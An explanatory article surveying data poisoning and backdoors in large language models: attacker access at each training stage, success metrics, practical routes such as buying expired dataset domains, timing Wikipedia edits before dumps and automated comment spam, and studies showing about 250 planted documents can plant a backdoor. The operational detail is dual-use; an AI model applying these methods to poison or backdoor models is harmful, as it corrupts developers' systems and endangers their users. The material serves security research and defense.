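# Adversaries who shape training data and model weights before deployment

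## Who can attack a model before it is released

A large language model is a program that writes text, and its behavior comes from billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs huge quantities of text through the program and adjusts the weights until the program's predictions of the next piece of text improve. Anyone who can influence the text, the training process or the stored weights can therefore influence what the finished model does. In data poisoning, an attacker places or alters training examples so that the model learns something its developer did not choose.

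Attacks on training data are older than language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, dates the first cases to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. Attacks on image classifiers came later. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) counts a 2017 experiment as the first poisoning attack on a deep neural network. The attacker in that experiment digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training pictures, which caused the model to misclassify images in ways the attacker chose. Language models give attackers more opportunities, because developers take most of the training text from the public web and then put the model through several further stages, each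 of which involves other people.

### The stages of training, and the people at each

Development begins with crawling, in which software copies public web pages in bulk because larger models need more text. One estimate that Vassilev and colleagues cite suggests that a model with 520 billion weights needs 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), more than any staff could read. Anyone who publishes on the web can place text in the crawler's path, and so can anyone who buys a domain that a published dataset still lists as a source.

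Next, filtering programs remove duplicates, spam and poor writing, along with some planted text. The chance that a planted text survives into the final corpus is its inclusion probability. Most laboratory experiments start with the poison already in the corpus. Filtering can also add to the people who handle the data before training, because a developer can start from a public corpus of cleaned web text that others compile or host.

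During pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in the corpus. The result, a base model, can continue any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. From this stage on, the web publisher can no longer influence the model. The developer's engineers control the training code, the order of the data and the files that hold the weights. Outside programmers also have some influence, through the open-source libraries the code relies on.

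Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent (a model that can take actions, such as running commands). It starts with instruction fine-tuning on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers, many of them written by contractors. Some developers also collect examples from outside users, which the survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) lists as one way attackers can poison training data. In preference training, annotators compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers either train a second model, the reward model, to predict those marks, or adjust the weights directly on the marked pairs. Because the annotators' judgments are the training data, a dishonest annotator can corrupt it without writing any text. Post-training also includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

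Papers differ on how exposed post-training data is to attackers. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as usually private and safe. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often gather fine-tuning data from external contractors and that an adversary could infiltrate this workforce, though it adds that the feasibility of this is less studied. Both descriptions can be right for different attackers, since a hired annotator has access to this data and someone who only runs a website does not.

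In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the score for each attempt guides how its weights are updated. The score may come from the reward model or from a program that checks the outcome. In their small-scale reproduction of the whole training sequence, Hu and colleagues used an open-source training environment and rewarded their models for solving command-line tasks that software could verify. Whoever writes such tasks and checks decides what earns a reward.

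The developer then evaluates the model's abilities and behavior. Few outsiders can change anything at this stage, but any behavior planted earlier must stay hidden while testers run their ordinary prompts.

Companies release models in two main ways. Some keep the weights and let customers send requests over the internet. Others publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them, and these are called open-weight models. Other developers can then train an open-weight model further and release the result. A firm may fine-tune one without seeing the data it was trained on, and may also merge in an adapter, a small file of extra weights, from a sharing site. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, count distributing such adapters as a separate kind of access, alongside tampering with training data, editing weights, and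 uploading data to a company's fine-tuning service.

### What each attacker controls

Four groups can attack a model during training: web publishers, data workers, suppliers of models and components, and insiders at the developer. Web publishers and data workers can insert or modify some of the training examples, which Vassilev and colleagues call training data control. Suppliers, and insiders with the right permissions, have model control, meaning they can change the weights themselves. Attacks that use model control are called model poisoning. Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on both kinds of attack and found that researchers use the word "poisoning" for either one. They consider this confusion dangerous in itself because the techniques and implications differ so much. Someone who supplies a finished model can rewrite the training objective, while someone who supplies data has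 to guess what the victim will do with it.

An attacker who works only through training data controls little else. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned instruction data, the attacker can add a small number of request-and-answer pairs to a dataset but has no control over the base weights, the training algorithm, the order of the data or the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator puts ahead of every conversation). The web publisher in the experiments of Hu and colleagues has even less to work with, and does not know the model's architecture, the mixture of clean data or the format in which the deployed agent will receive its conversations. The positions with the least control are open to the most people, since anyone can publish a web page but only a handful of employees can overwrite a weight file.

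What an attacker knows matters as much as what they can access. Fendley and colleagues note that many data poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can test attacks against it. These results are more relevant to attacks by insiders, or attacks on developers who publish their training recipes, than to attacks by outsiders without that knowledge.

### Backdoors and their measurement

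Some poisoning changes a model's behavior broadly, for instance by slanting its answers on political subjects. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. The trigger may be a string of characters, a topic, a writing style or a circumstance. The model's response to the trigger is called the payload. The model might produce gibberish or comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, and an agent might run a command the attacker chose.

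An attacker ordinarily has to reach a model twice to use a backdoor. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who needs deep access during training to plant the behavior but only a query to the finished model to trigger it. NIST's glossary adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, so that the backdoor does not activate by accident and arouse suspicion. A rare string will not appear unless someone delivers it. Hu and colleagues also tested file paths of a kind that a target company's machines would naturally contain, with the victim supplying the trigger. Such a trigger is rare elsewhere but common at the target, so the attacker does not have to reach the model again.

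The standard yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered tests in which the model produces the payload. Fendley and colleagues write it as an average over n triggered inputs:

ASR(M) = (1/n) Σ F(yᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Here M is the poisoned model, xᵢ is a triggered input, yᵢ is its reference answer, and F is a score between 0 and 1 for how far the output meets the attacker's aim. Persistence, ASR(δ(M)), is the same quantity after some further change δ to the model, such as more training on clean data. A high ASR is of little use to an attacker if the backdoor also activates without the trigger, so Souly and colleagues report two other measures. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered tests in which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs that contain something similar to the trigger.

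Published success rates are not always comparable. In their headline figures, Hu and colleagues try each prompt 32 times and count a success if any attempt produces the payload, reasoning that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times. By this measure, a payload that appeared in 5% of independent attempts would score about 81%.

The dose also has two measures. Poison count is the absolute number of planted documents, and poison rate is their share of the training data. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. In the 12 billion tokens that go into a model with 600 million weights, that is a rate of 0.0035%. In the 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion weights it is 0.00016%. The count is the same and the rate has fallen about 22-fold. An attacker who instead had to hold the rate at 0.1% would need roughly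 7,000 such documents for the smaller corpus and 155,000 for the larger one. If success depends on the rate, growth protects models; if it depends on the count, growth does nothing for them, and a bigger corpus merely offers more places to hide 250 documents. (These rates are shares of tokens. Fendley and colleagues define the rate over examples, which gives another number whenever the poisoned documents are longer or shorter than the rest.)

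### Attackers who leave the weights alone

The attacks that most users have heard of happen after a model is released. An inference-time attacker can only send inputs to the finished model or place text where the model will process it. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get around the model's restrictions. Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it can treat untrusted text as a command. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never interacts with the model directly, but plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will process for someone else.

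An attack that puts hostile text in a model's input leaves the weights unchanged. It works only while the text is in the input, and an operator who keeps logs can find the text later. Poisoning changes the weights, so the change is present in every copy of the model and in every conversation. The log of a conversation that triggers it may contain nothing more unusual than a file path.

Most cases fall on one side of this line or the other, but four are awkward.

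Someone who publishes a page so that a chatbot with web search will retrieve it and repeat its claims is carrying out an inference-time attack. The attack changes no weights, which is why Li and colleagues exclude prompts and retrieved content from their definition of a fine-tuning attack. If the page is taken down, the chatbot recovers once the search index updates. But if a crawler collects the page for the next model's training corpus, its author becomes a training-time attacker with no further effort, and taking the page down afterwards no longer helps.

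An employee who rewrites a chatbot's system prompt before launch closely resembles the insider described above, and the change affects every user. But restoring the old prompt undoes it. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform around a model to conventional cybersecurity, and this one belongs there unless the developer later fine-tunes on conversations recorded under the altered prompt, because the attack could then affect the model's weights.

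Users who strip the safeguards from an open-weight model change its weights. NIST's taxonomy calls this "fine-tuning circumvention" and lists it under model control, alongside model poisoning. It differs from poisoning because the change comes after release and the people running the model know what they have done to it. But if they upload the altered model with a reassuring description and a firm builds a product on it, the tampering happened before the firm's deployment. "Before release" therefore has to mean before release by whoever was deceived.

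Training data can also harm a model without an attacker. Li and colleagues found in their own tests that benign fine-tuning examples can compromise the safety training of an instruction-tuned model. They call this kind of shift, which needs no trigger, safety alignment drift. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that involve no adversary, so a model that loses its refusals after ordinary fine-tuning does not count as an attack. It still shows how sensitive weights are to data, which is a reason to worry about attackers. Such failures also give real attackers some cover, because a developer who notices odd behavior cannot immediately tell whether anyone intended it.

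### The argument in six premises

The claim that training-time attackers are a distinct and serious threat depends on six premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Access: attackers can get poisoned data or altered weights into the pipeline of a developer worth attacking.
2. Small dose: the amount of poison they need stays within their means even as training corpora grow.
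3. Persistence: the planted behavior survives the clean training that follows, safety training included.
4. Spread: it passes to other models, chiefly those that people build on a poisoned base.
5. Payoff: it gives the attacker something that a cheaper attack on the finished model would not.
6. Concealment: neither the developer nor later users find it before it does harm.

These premises matter more for some attackers than for others. A web publisher needs the first three together, because its text is a small part of the mix and several stages of clean training come between the corpus and the product. An insider who edits the weights just before launch can ignore dose and hardly needs persistence, but has to get past colleagues. The supplier of an open-weight base model gets access when others choose its model, and spread then multiplies the effect of whatever went into it. Every attacker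 needs a payoff. If a jailbreak would achieve the same result with no such effort, there is no reason to poison anything, even if the other five premises hold.

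## Getting planted text into a web-scraped pretraining corpus

Most laboratory experiments assume the attacker already has access to the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider with little money could get malicious examples into a large dataset. Both depended on how dataset maintainers worked in 2022, and some of those practices have since changed.

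### Buying expired domains

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses and captions, without the images themselves, because storing hundreds of terabytes is expensive and redistributing other people's pictures is risky under privacy and copyright law. Users download the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the publisher looked at them. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this gap split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the downloader see different content at the same address.

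The attack is cheap because domain names are rented. When an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and serve whatever they like from it. The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets. They counted a domain as buyable if it no longer existed in the internet's address system and a registrar was offering it for sale, then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of captioned images. For $1,000, the share ranged from 0.02% to 0.79% across the ten datasets. (A table in the revised paper, which adds three datasets from 2023, gives a range of at least 0.01% to at least 0.61%.) Older datasets were easier targets because more of their domains had lapsed. But COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, $1,000 would already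 have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

The attack works only if people still download the dataset, so the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset, returned only error messages, and logged the requests. After discarding ordinary web crawlers, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a local copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images per target picture, or 0.00025% of the data. The model mislabeled 60% of the target pictures.

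They then looked for signs that someone had already done this by searching for domains that had changed both owner and images. They found one match in one dataset, a domain belonging to a speculator who was showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M.

Six datasets now come with hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal a swapped file, and the most popular download tool can check them. LAION (2024), the organization behind several of these collections, has since removed links to suspected child abuse images from its five-billion-image dataset and reissued it. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* reports that the new version is still a list of links, each with a hash. The reviewers of the 2023 paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. The researchers replied that it was missing from every large dataset of the previous decade, and that three more had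 come out without hashes after they published their warning.

For a language model, split-view poisoning matters less than those prices suggest. In an image-caption dataset, the attacker controls the image but cannot change the caption. Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, which crawls the web and publishes the copies itself. Everyone who downloads a given release gets the same stored text, so an attacker cannot alter it later. An attacker who buys a lapsed domain can only publish a page there and hope that the next crawl picks it up.

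### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a randomly timed edit has little chance of reaching a training corpus. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on the live site and instead publishes dumps, which are snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Carlini and colleagues realized that a malicious edit only has to be live when the snapshot is taken, and they call timing an edit this way frontrunning. Once the edit is in the dump it stays there, even if a volunteer removes it from the live article ten minutes later.

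The timing was easy to work out. In 2022 the English Wikipedia began a dump on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers, and the whole job took nearly a day. The speed barely changed from one dump to the next, so the previous dump predicted the next one:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the start of the dump, which Wikimedia announces, tᵢ is the time a program copies article i, and "prev" marks the same times in the previous dump. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit but not the time each article is copied. The researchers narrowed each copying time to an interval by checking which edits the previous dump included and which came just too late. Most of their predictions for the next dump were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

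An attacker who edits an encyclopedia page too early gives moderators time to revert the change, and one who edits too late misses the snapshot. The researchers found in 18 months of edit records that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. They estimated that, with the best timing, 6.5% of malicious edits to the English edition would have reached the snapshot. The rate was higher in 22 of the 35 other languages they tested, since smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy and have more predictable snapshot schedules. Across all the languages, the rate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

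At a success rate of 6.5%, an attacker would need about 3,850 well-timed edits in a day to get 250 poisoned articles into the snapshot, the number of documents that Souly and colleagues found sufficient to plant a backdoor. That many edits would attract attention, and the researchers expected rate limits and bans to keep real attackers well below their 6.5% estimate. But they also assumed that attackers would try each article only once and wouldn't favor articles that few people watch, which could make the estimate too low. They made no edits themselves, so nobody knows which effect would be larger.

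Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records that Wikimedia dropped the mid-month dump in January 2026 and moved to a monthly schedule. Wikimedia also began publishing new export files and deprecated some of the old ones, but the file with the current text of articles stays in the old system. Staff planned to recommend the new files as more stable, and nobody in the discussion mentioned poisoning. None of the listed changes shuffles the copying order or holds a snapshot back for review, the remedies Carlini and colleagues had proposed. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page now offers snapshots once a month, so an attacker has 12 chances a year instead of 24.

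Developers can also get the same articles from other sources. Wikimedia Enterprise (2025), the foundation's commercial service, released a version of English and French Wikipedia prepared for machine learning, and the service's snapshot on the model-sharing site Hugging Face dates from May 2026. An edit timed for the public dump might not reach a developer who uses either.

### Comments on other people's pages

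Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the public corpus used to train the OLMo 3 models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies how an attacker could plant text on the rest of the web. The attacker is an ordinary internet user who does not know which pages a crawler will visit and has no access to any developer's systems, but who can post automated comments on a very large number of sites. The method comes from online propaganda, in which one operator runs many automated accounts, but here the comments are meant to be collected by a crawler.

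Graf and colleagues split the inclusion probability into three factors:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The first factor is the chance that a page has somewhere to put the planted text. The second is the chance that the text is still there after software converts the page to plain text, and the third is the chance that the page passes the developer's filters. The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor applies only to the pages that got through the previous step.

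To estimate the first factor, they searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl release for traces of comment software and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they took stored copies of such pages and replaced an existing comment with a planted question and answer, 37.5 words long on average. They then ran the text extractor used for Dolma 3, which strips out menus and other clutter, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived. Finally, they applied the three Dolma 3 filters: a set of rules about blocked addresses, length, symbols and repetition, a filter that keeps only English, and a classifier that scores the quality of the writing. Of the pages that reached the filters, 5.5% passed all three.

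For a million crawled pages, the losses look like this:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The inclusion probability is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15% and doesn't explain the difference.) Graf and colleagues point out that this is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. An attacker's share could only get that high if they commented on every page in Common Crawl that has comments.

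An attacker who wants n documents in the corpus needs about n/p attempts, where p is the probability that each attempt succeeds. For n = 250, that is roughly 190,000 pages if p is 0.13%, or 167,000 if p is 0.15%. Graf and colleagues allow for a lower probability than they measured and estimate that the attacker would need between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider achievable with automated commenting.

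Most of those 190,000 attempts would land on pages without comments, which a program can skip with almost no effort. The attacker has to post only 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300, comments, which is a small spam campaign.

An attacker might need even fewer comments, because the filters evaluate the whole page rather than the comment alone. Pages with their original comments pass at a rate of 7.2%, not far above the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, and survival did not improve significantly. This suggests that attackers would gain more from choosing better pages than from rewording their comments. The Dolma 3 filters are public, so an attacker could run candidate pages through them before posting anything. If that screening worked perfectly, a few hundred comments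 would be enough, but how well it would work in practice is unknown.

An attacker might need far more than 250 comments because comments are short. A 37.5-word comment is about 50 tokens, so 250 of them hold only about 3% as much poisoned text as the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. If the amount of text matters, the attacker would need some 8,400 comments in the corpus, which means over 200,000 posted comments or attempts on more than six million pages.

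The second is rewriting. Some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose before training, and the 0.13% figure doesn't account for this step. Graf and colleagues paraphrased pages carrying different kinds of poison. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. The trigger strings used in conventional backdoors survived in only 6.7%, and the random characters that teach a model to produce gibberish survived in 1.2%.

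### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues found that text placed in ads does not reach the corpus at all. Advertising would otherwise seem a better route than comments, because anyone with a budget can buy space on thousands of sites at once through automated exchanges, and the site owners never approve the individual ads.

Common Crawl saves each page as the server first sends it, before a browser runs its scripts. Ads sold by auction are not yet on the page, because the auction takes place while the page loads. Of more than a million ad slots on 330,567 pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders. Most of the rest were signals the researchers could not classify, a few were image banners, and none were text ads.

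A crawler that runs the scripts does no better. The researchers revisited 10,000 pages with an automated browser, and most slots filled. But 75.9% of them held a frame from another site, whose contents browsers keep separate from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, none of it from an advertiser. Two-thirds of that text was topic links that Google generates when no ad fills the slot, and the rest was stray code.

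The study leaves out sponsored articles and banners that a site sells directly. A sponsored article puts an outsider's words in the body of the page, but each one needs a publisher's agreement, so it is hard to place as many as a 0.13% success rate requires.

### How far to trust the 0.13%

The greatest uncertainty is how the attack would work on live websites, because the researchers, for good ethical reasons, posted nothing on them. They did show on test copies of WordPress, the software behind 85.2% of the pages with comments, that automated comments go through when settings allow anonymous posting and that the extractor keeps the text intact. But real sites have spam filters, moderators and login requirements. The 3.4% counts pages where the researchers detected comments, not pages that would accept a new one from a stranger. In an appendix they report that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages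 with comments, about 23%, allow posting without an account. If attackers could use only those pages, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03% and the number of attempted pages would rise to roughly 820,000. The 23% is itself uncertain, because 372,883 is more pages than the main study scanned, so the two counts cannot describe the same sample.

The estimate also doesn't account for whether the crawler would return to a page after the comment goes up and before a moderator deletes it, because the sample consists of pages that Common Crawl had already collected. If only one comment in ten were crawled before being deleted, the attacker would have to post 63,000 comments instead of 6,300. A determined spammer could still do that, but it would be much harder to hide.

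The estimate, which uses Common Crawl as a stand-in for developers' web data, applies most directly to open corpora. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb. The large AI companies run their own crawlers, which may visit different pages, return more or less often and filter differently, so the estimate could be too high or too low for them. A company that avoids obscure blogs would collect fewer planted comments, while one whose crawler runs scripts might also collect comment sections that Common Crawl misses.

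Every filtering result comes from the Dolma 3 pipeline. The three factors multiply, so if another pipeline let through a tenth as many pages, the attack would take ten times as much work. A stricter quality filter would not necessarily stop a careful attacker, because it also narrows the corpus to well-written pages, some of which have comment sections. The estimate doesn't apply to models in other languages because the pipeline keeps only English pages. Graf and colleagues expect smaller languages to be more exposed because planted comments would make up a larger share of the text, which fits what Carlini and colleagues found for Wikipedia.

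Licensed data is a better defense for some developers. Text that a company buys from a book publisher or a scientific journal never passes through an anonymous comment box, though an archive bought from a discussion forum would be full of text from strangers. Licensing protects a model only to the extent that licensed text replaces web text, because adding licensed documents to a web crawl doesn't remove any planted pages.

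## How many planted documents are enough

An attacker has to plant enough pages or comments to change a model's behavior, and before late 2025 researchers usually expressed that amount as a percentage of the training data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors during pretraining, assuming an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training data. They trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so a given percentage always meant the same number of documents, and their results could not show whether the percentage or the number mattered.

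Developers generally train larger models on more text, roughly 20 tokens for each weight under a widely used rule. An attacker who needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data must therefore plant more documents as models grow. To make up 0.1% of an 11-trillion-token corpus, the attacker would have to plant about 6.5 million documents of 1,680 tokens each.

### 72 models and three doses

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested the assumption that an attacker must poison a certain percentage of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, and trained the two smaller sizes again on half and on double that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination of model and corpus, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated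 each run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make the models produce gibberish when they saw a trigger. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. To test the backdoor, the researchers had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They judged that a rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

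The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's data. That model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, and the extra text did not protect it. The backdoor also appeared in each model after a similar number of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

Larger models learn more from each example, which could have hidden a diluting effect of the clean text if the two canceled out. The runs on half and double the data test for this at a fixed model size. In those runs, 250 documents were enough for the 600-million-weight model whether it trained on 6 billion tokens or 24 billion.

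The experiment tested only three numbers of planted documents, which leaves the exact threshold uncertain. At every corpus size it lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, so it could have risen as much as 2.5-fold from the smallest corpus to the largest without changing the final results. "Near-constant", the researchers' term, is about as strong a description as the experiment allows.

### German, batches and fine-tuning

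Gibberish is a sign that a model has broken down, which might be unusually easy to cause. The researchers therefore tried a payload that leaves the model fluent but switches its output from English to German. They took a 6.9-billion-weight model from Pythia, a family of open models, and resumed its training from a published copy of the weights saved at the halfway point. At every poison rate they tried, from 0.1% to 5%, attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed.

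The arrangement of the poisoned examples made some difference. Training updates a model's weights once per batch of examples, and when the researchers packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of successive updates to form, so 40 poisoned examples in one batch would teach less than 40 spread over 40 batches. When batches consisted entirely of poison, about four were enough, whether the model had previously trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean examples. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned examples, probably more than the attack would have needed if they had been spread out. An outsider's documents, scattered at random through a huge corpus, will rarely share a batch.

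The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples they needed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, where 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave the German backdoor a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes from 1,000 to 100,000. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, had a much larger effect, but an attacker who only supplies data can't control it. The attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest.

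For the Llama results, the researchers fitted this formula:

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the fine-tuning set and β is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives a β of about 30 when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The formula they fitted to the Pythia pretraining results does not contain n. They warn that many other functions behave similarly over the range they tested, so neither formula reliably predicts what happens with much larger datasets.

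### When clean data helps the attacker

In some fine-tuning experiments, adding clean data makes a backdoor stronger, so the number of poisoned documents is not all that matters. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the same model had written under instructions to answer in German. Each request for a list mentioned a particular first name, which served as the trigger. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, written without the German instruction in reply to requests that did not mention the name. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a question included the name, and never otherwise. Without the clean lists, even twenty times as many poisoned ones produced German in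 at most 4% of answers.

The proposed explanation is that when every example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), the data don't show which one goes with German, and training tends to link German to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the name show that the name is the cause.

Attackers still need a minimum number of poisoned examples. In another experiment, the poisoned examples contained outdated bird names and were meant to make the model adopt a 19th-century persona. Google's Gemma-3-4b-it adopted the persona in 77.3% of triggered answers when 600 of 20,600 examples were poisoned, but in only 7.7% when 100 were poisoned in a set of the same size.

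The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated instruction data weakened it. Most of a pretraining corpus is unrelated to any particular poison, so dilution may not help an attacker who publishes poisoned documents on the web in the same way. It could help an attacker who poisons fine-tuning data. In the Llama experiment of Souly and colleagues, each harmful request that contained the trigger and received a compliant answer had a counterpart that lacked the trigger and received a refusal. A developer's own safety data would supply such counterparts, so the attacker would not need to add them.

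### Why the count might hold steady

Nobody has established why the required count changes so little. One hypothesis is that if the trigger never occurs in clean text, that text contains nothing to contradict the link between trigger and payload, so adding more should do little to weaken it. This fits the statistical account of Clarke and colleagues, but it can't be the full explanation, because the German backdoor slowly faded when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data alone. Larger models may offset this fading by learning more from each poisoned document, which would agree with fine-tuning studies that found larger models easier to poison.

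Seddik and Seddik (2026) propose a mathematical mechanism in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* They analyze a single artificial neuron and calculate the trigger strength α needed when a fraction π of one class of the data carries the trigger. If the neuron cannot adapt its internal features to the data, α scales as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If it can adapt, as modern networks do, α scales as π^(−1/4), and the same attacker needs a trigger only about three times as strong.

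This shows why small amounts of poison might go further than older theory predicted, but it is only loosely connected to a constant count. The neuron trains on an idealized, infinite dataset, where poison can be measured only as a fraction, and the required trigger strength still rises as that fraction falls. Between the smallest and largest models of Souly and colleagues, each trained on 20 tokens per weight, the poison rate fell about 22-fold. By this formula, the trigger should have needed to be about twice as strong, but the researchers never strengthened it.

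The percentage is still the better guide to broader damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a fraction ε of the pretraining tokens, without planting a backdoor, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where C and a are constants fitted to the data. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything needs to corrupt a meaningful share of the corpus because all of the clean text counteracts the attack, whereas very little of it counteracts an attack that uses a rare trigger.

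### Poison that never contains the payload

A developer who suspects a particular payload can search the corpus for it, but only if the poisoned documents contain it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes a method called indirect data poisoning, which leaves the payload out of those documents. The researchers meant it to protect dataset owners, who could plant a secret in their data and later prove that someone had trained on it.

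The method uses gradients. A training example's gradient is the direction in which it pushes the model's weights. The poisoner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and uses a model of their own to compute g, the gradient that training on this pair would produce. They then search for a different text whose gradient, h, points the same way, by maximizing the cosine of the angle between the two:

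cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (|g| |h|)

A value of 1 means both texts push the weights in exactly the same direction. A model that trains on enough of these substitute texts moves toward the secret response without ever processing it. The search is awkward because tokens cannot change by small amounts. It therefore adjusted a blend of tokens at each position and converted the result into real text at the end.

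They tested the method on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights. In one experiment with a 360-million-weight model, the poison made up 0.003% of a 5-billion-token corpus. That is about 150,000 tokens, or 290 passages counting repeats, which is similar to the dose Souly and colleagues used. The researchers checked whether the secret response appeared among the model's 20 most likely next tokens, which would happen by chance about once in 2,500 tries. It appeared far more often than that, and the signal was stronger in larger models.

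The method has several weaknesses as an attack. Getting a token into the model's 20 most likely doesn't mean the model will reliably produce the payload. The poisoner needs the victim's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and has to train a comparable model first. The poisons worked on all three model sizes tested, but those models all used the same tokenizer. The crafted texts are also incoherent, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality, so an ordinary quality filter would have removed them, although a search for the payload would miss them.

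### Larger models, harmful payloads and filtered data

The largest corpus in the experiments of Souly and colleagues had 260 billion tokens. The corpus for a model with 520 billion weights is estimated at 11 trillion tokens, about 42 times as many. The experiments covered a 43-fold range of corpus sizes, so this extrapolation is about as large as the range tested. Even if the required number of planted documents rose 2.5-fold across that range, the most that the results at the three doses allow, and then kept rising at the same rate, the attacker would need only about 620 documents. Scale would protect the largest models only if the trend changed sharply somewhere beyond 13 billion weights.

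The number of planted documents needed might change for larger models, because they differ in design as well as size. Many are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token, and some developers add a stage after pretraining that emphasizes high-quality text. Hu and colleagues say the effect of this stage on poisoning is unknown.

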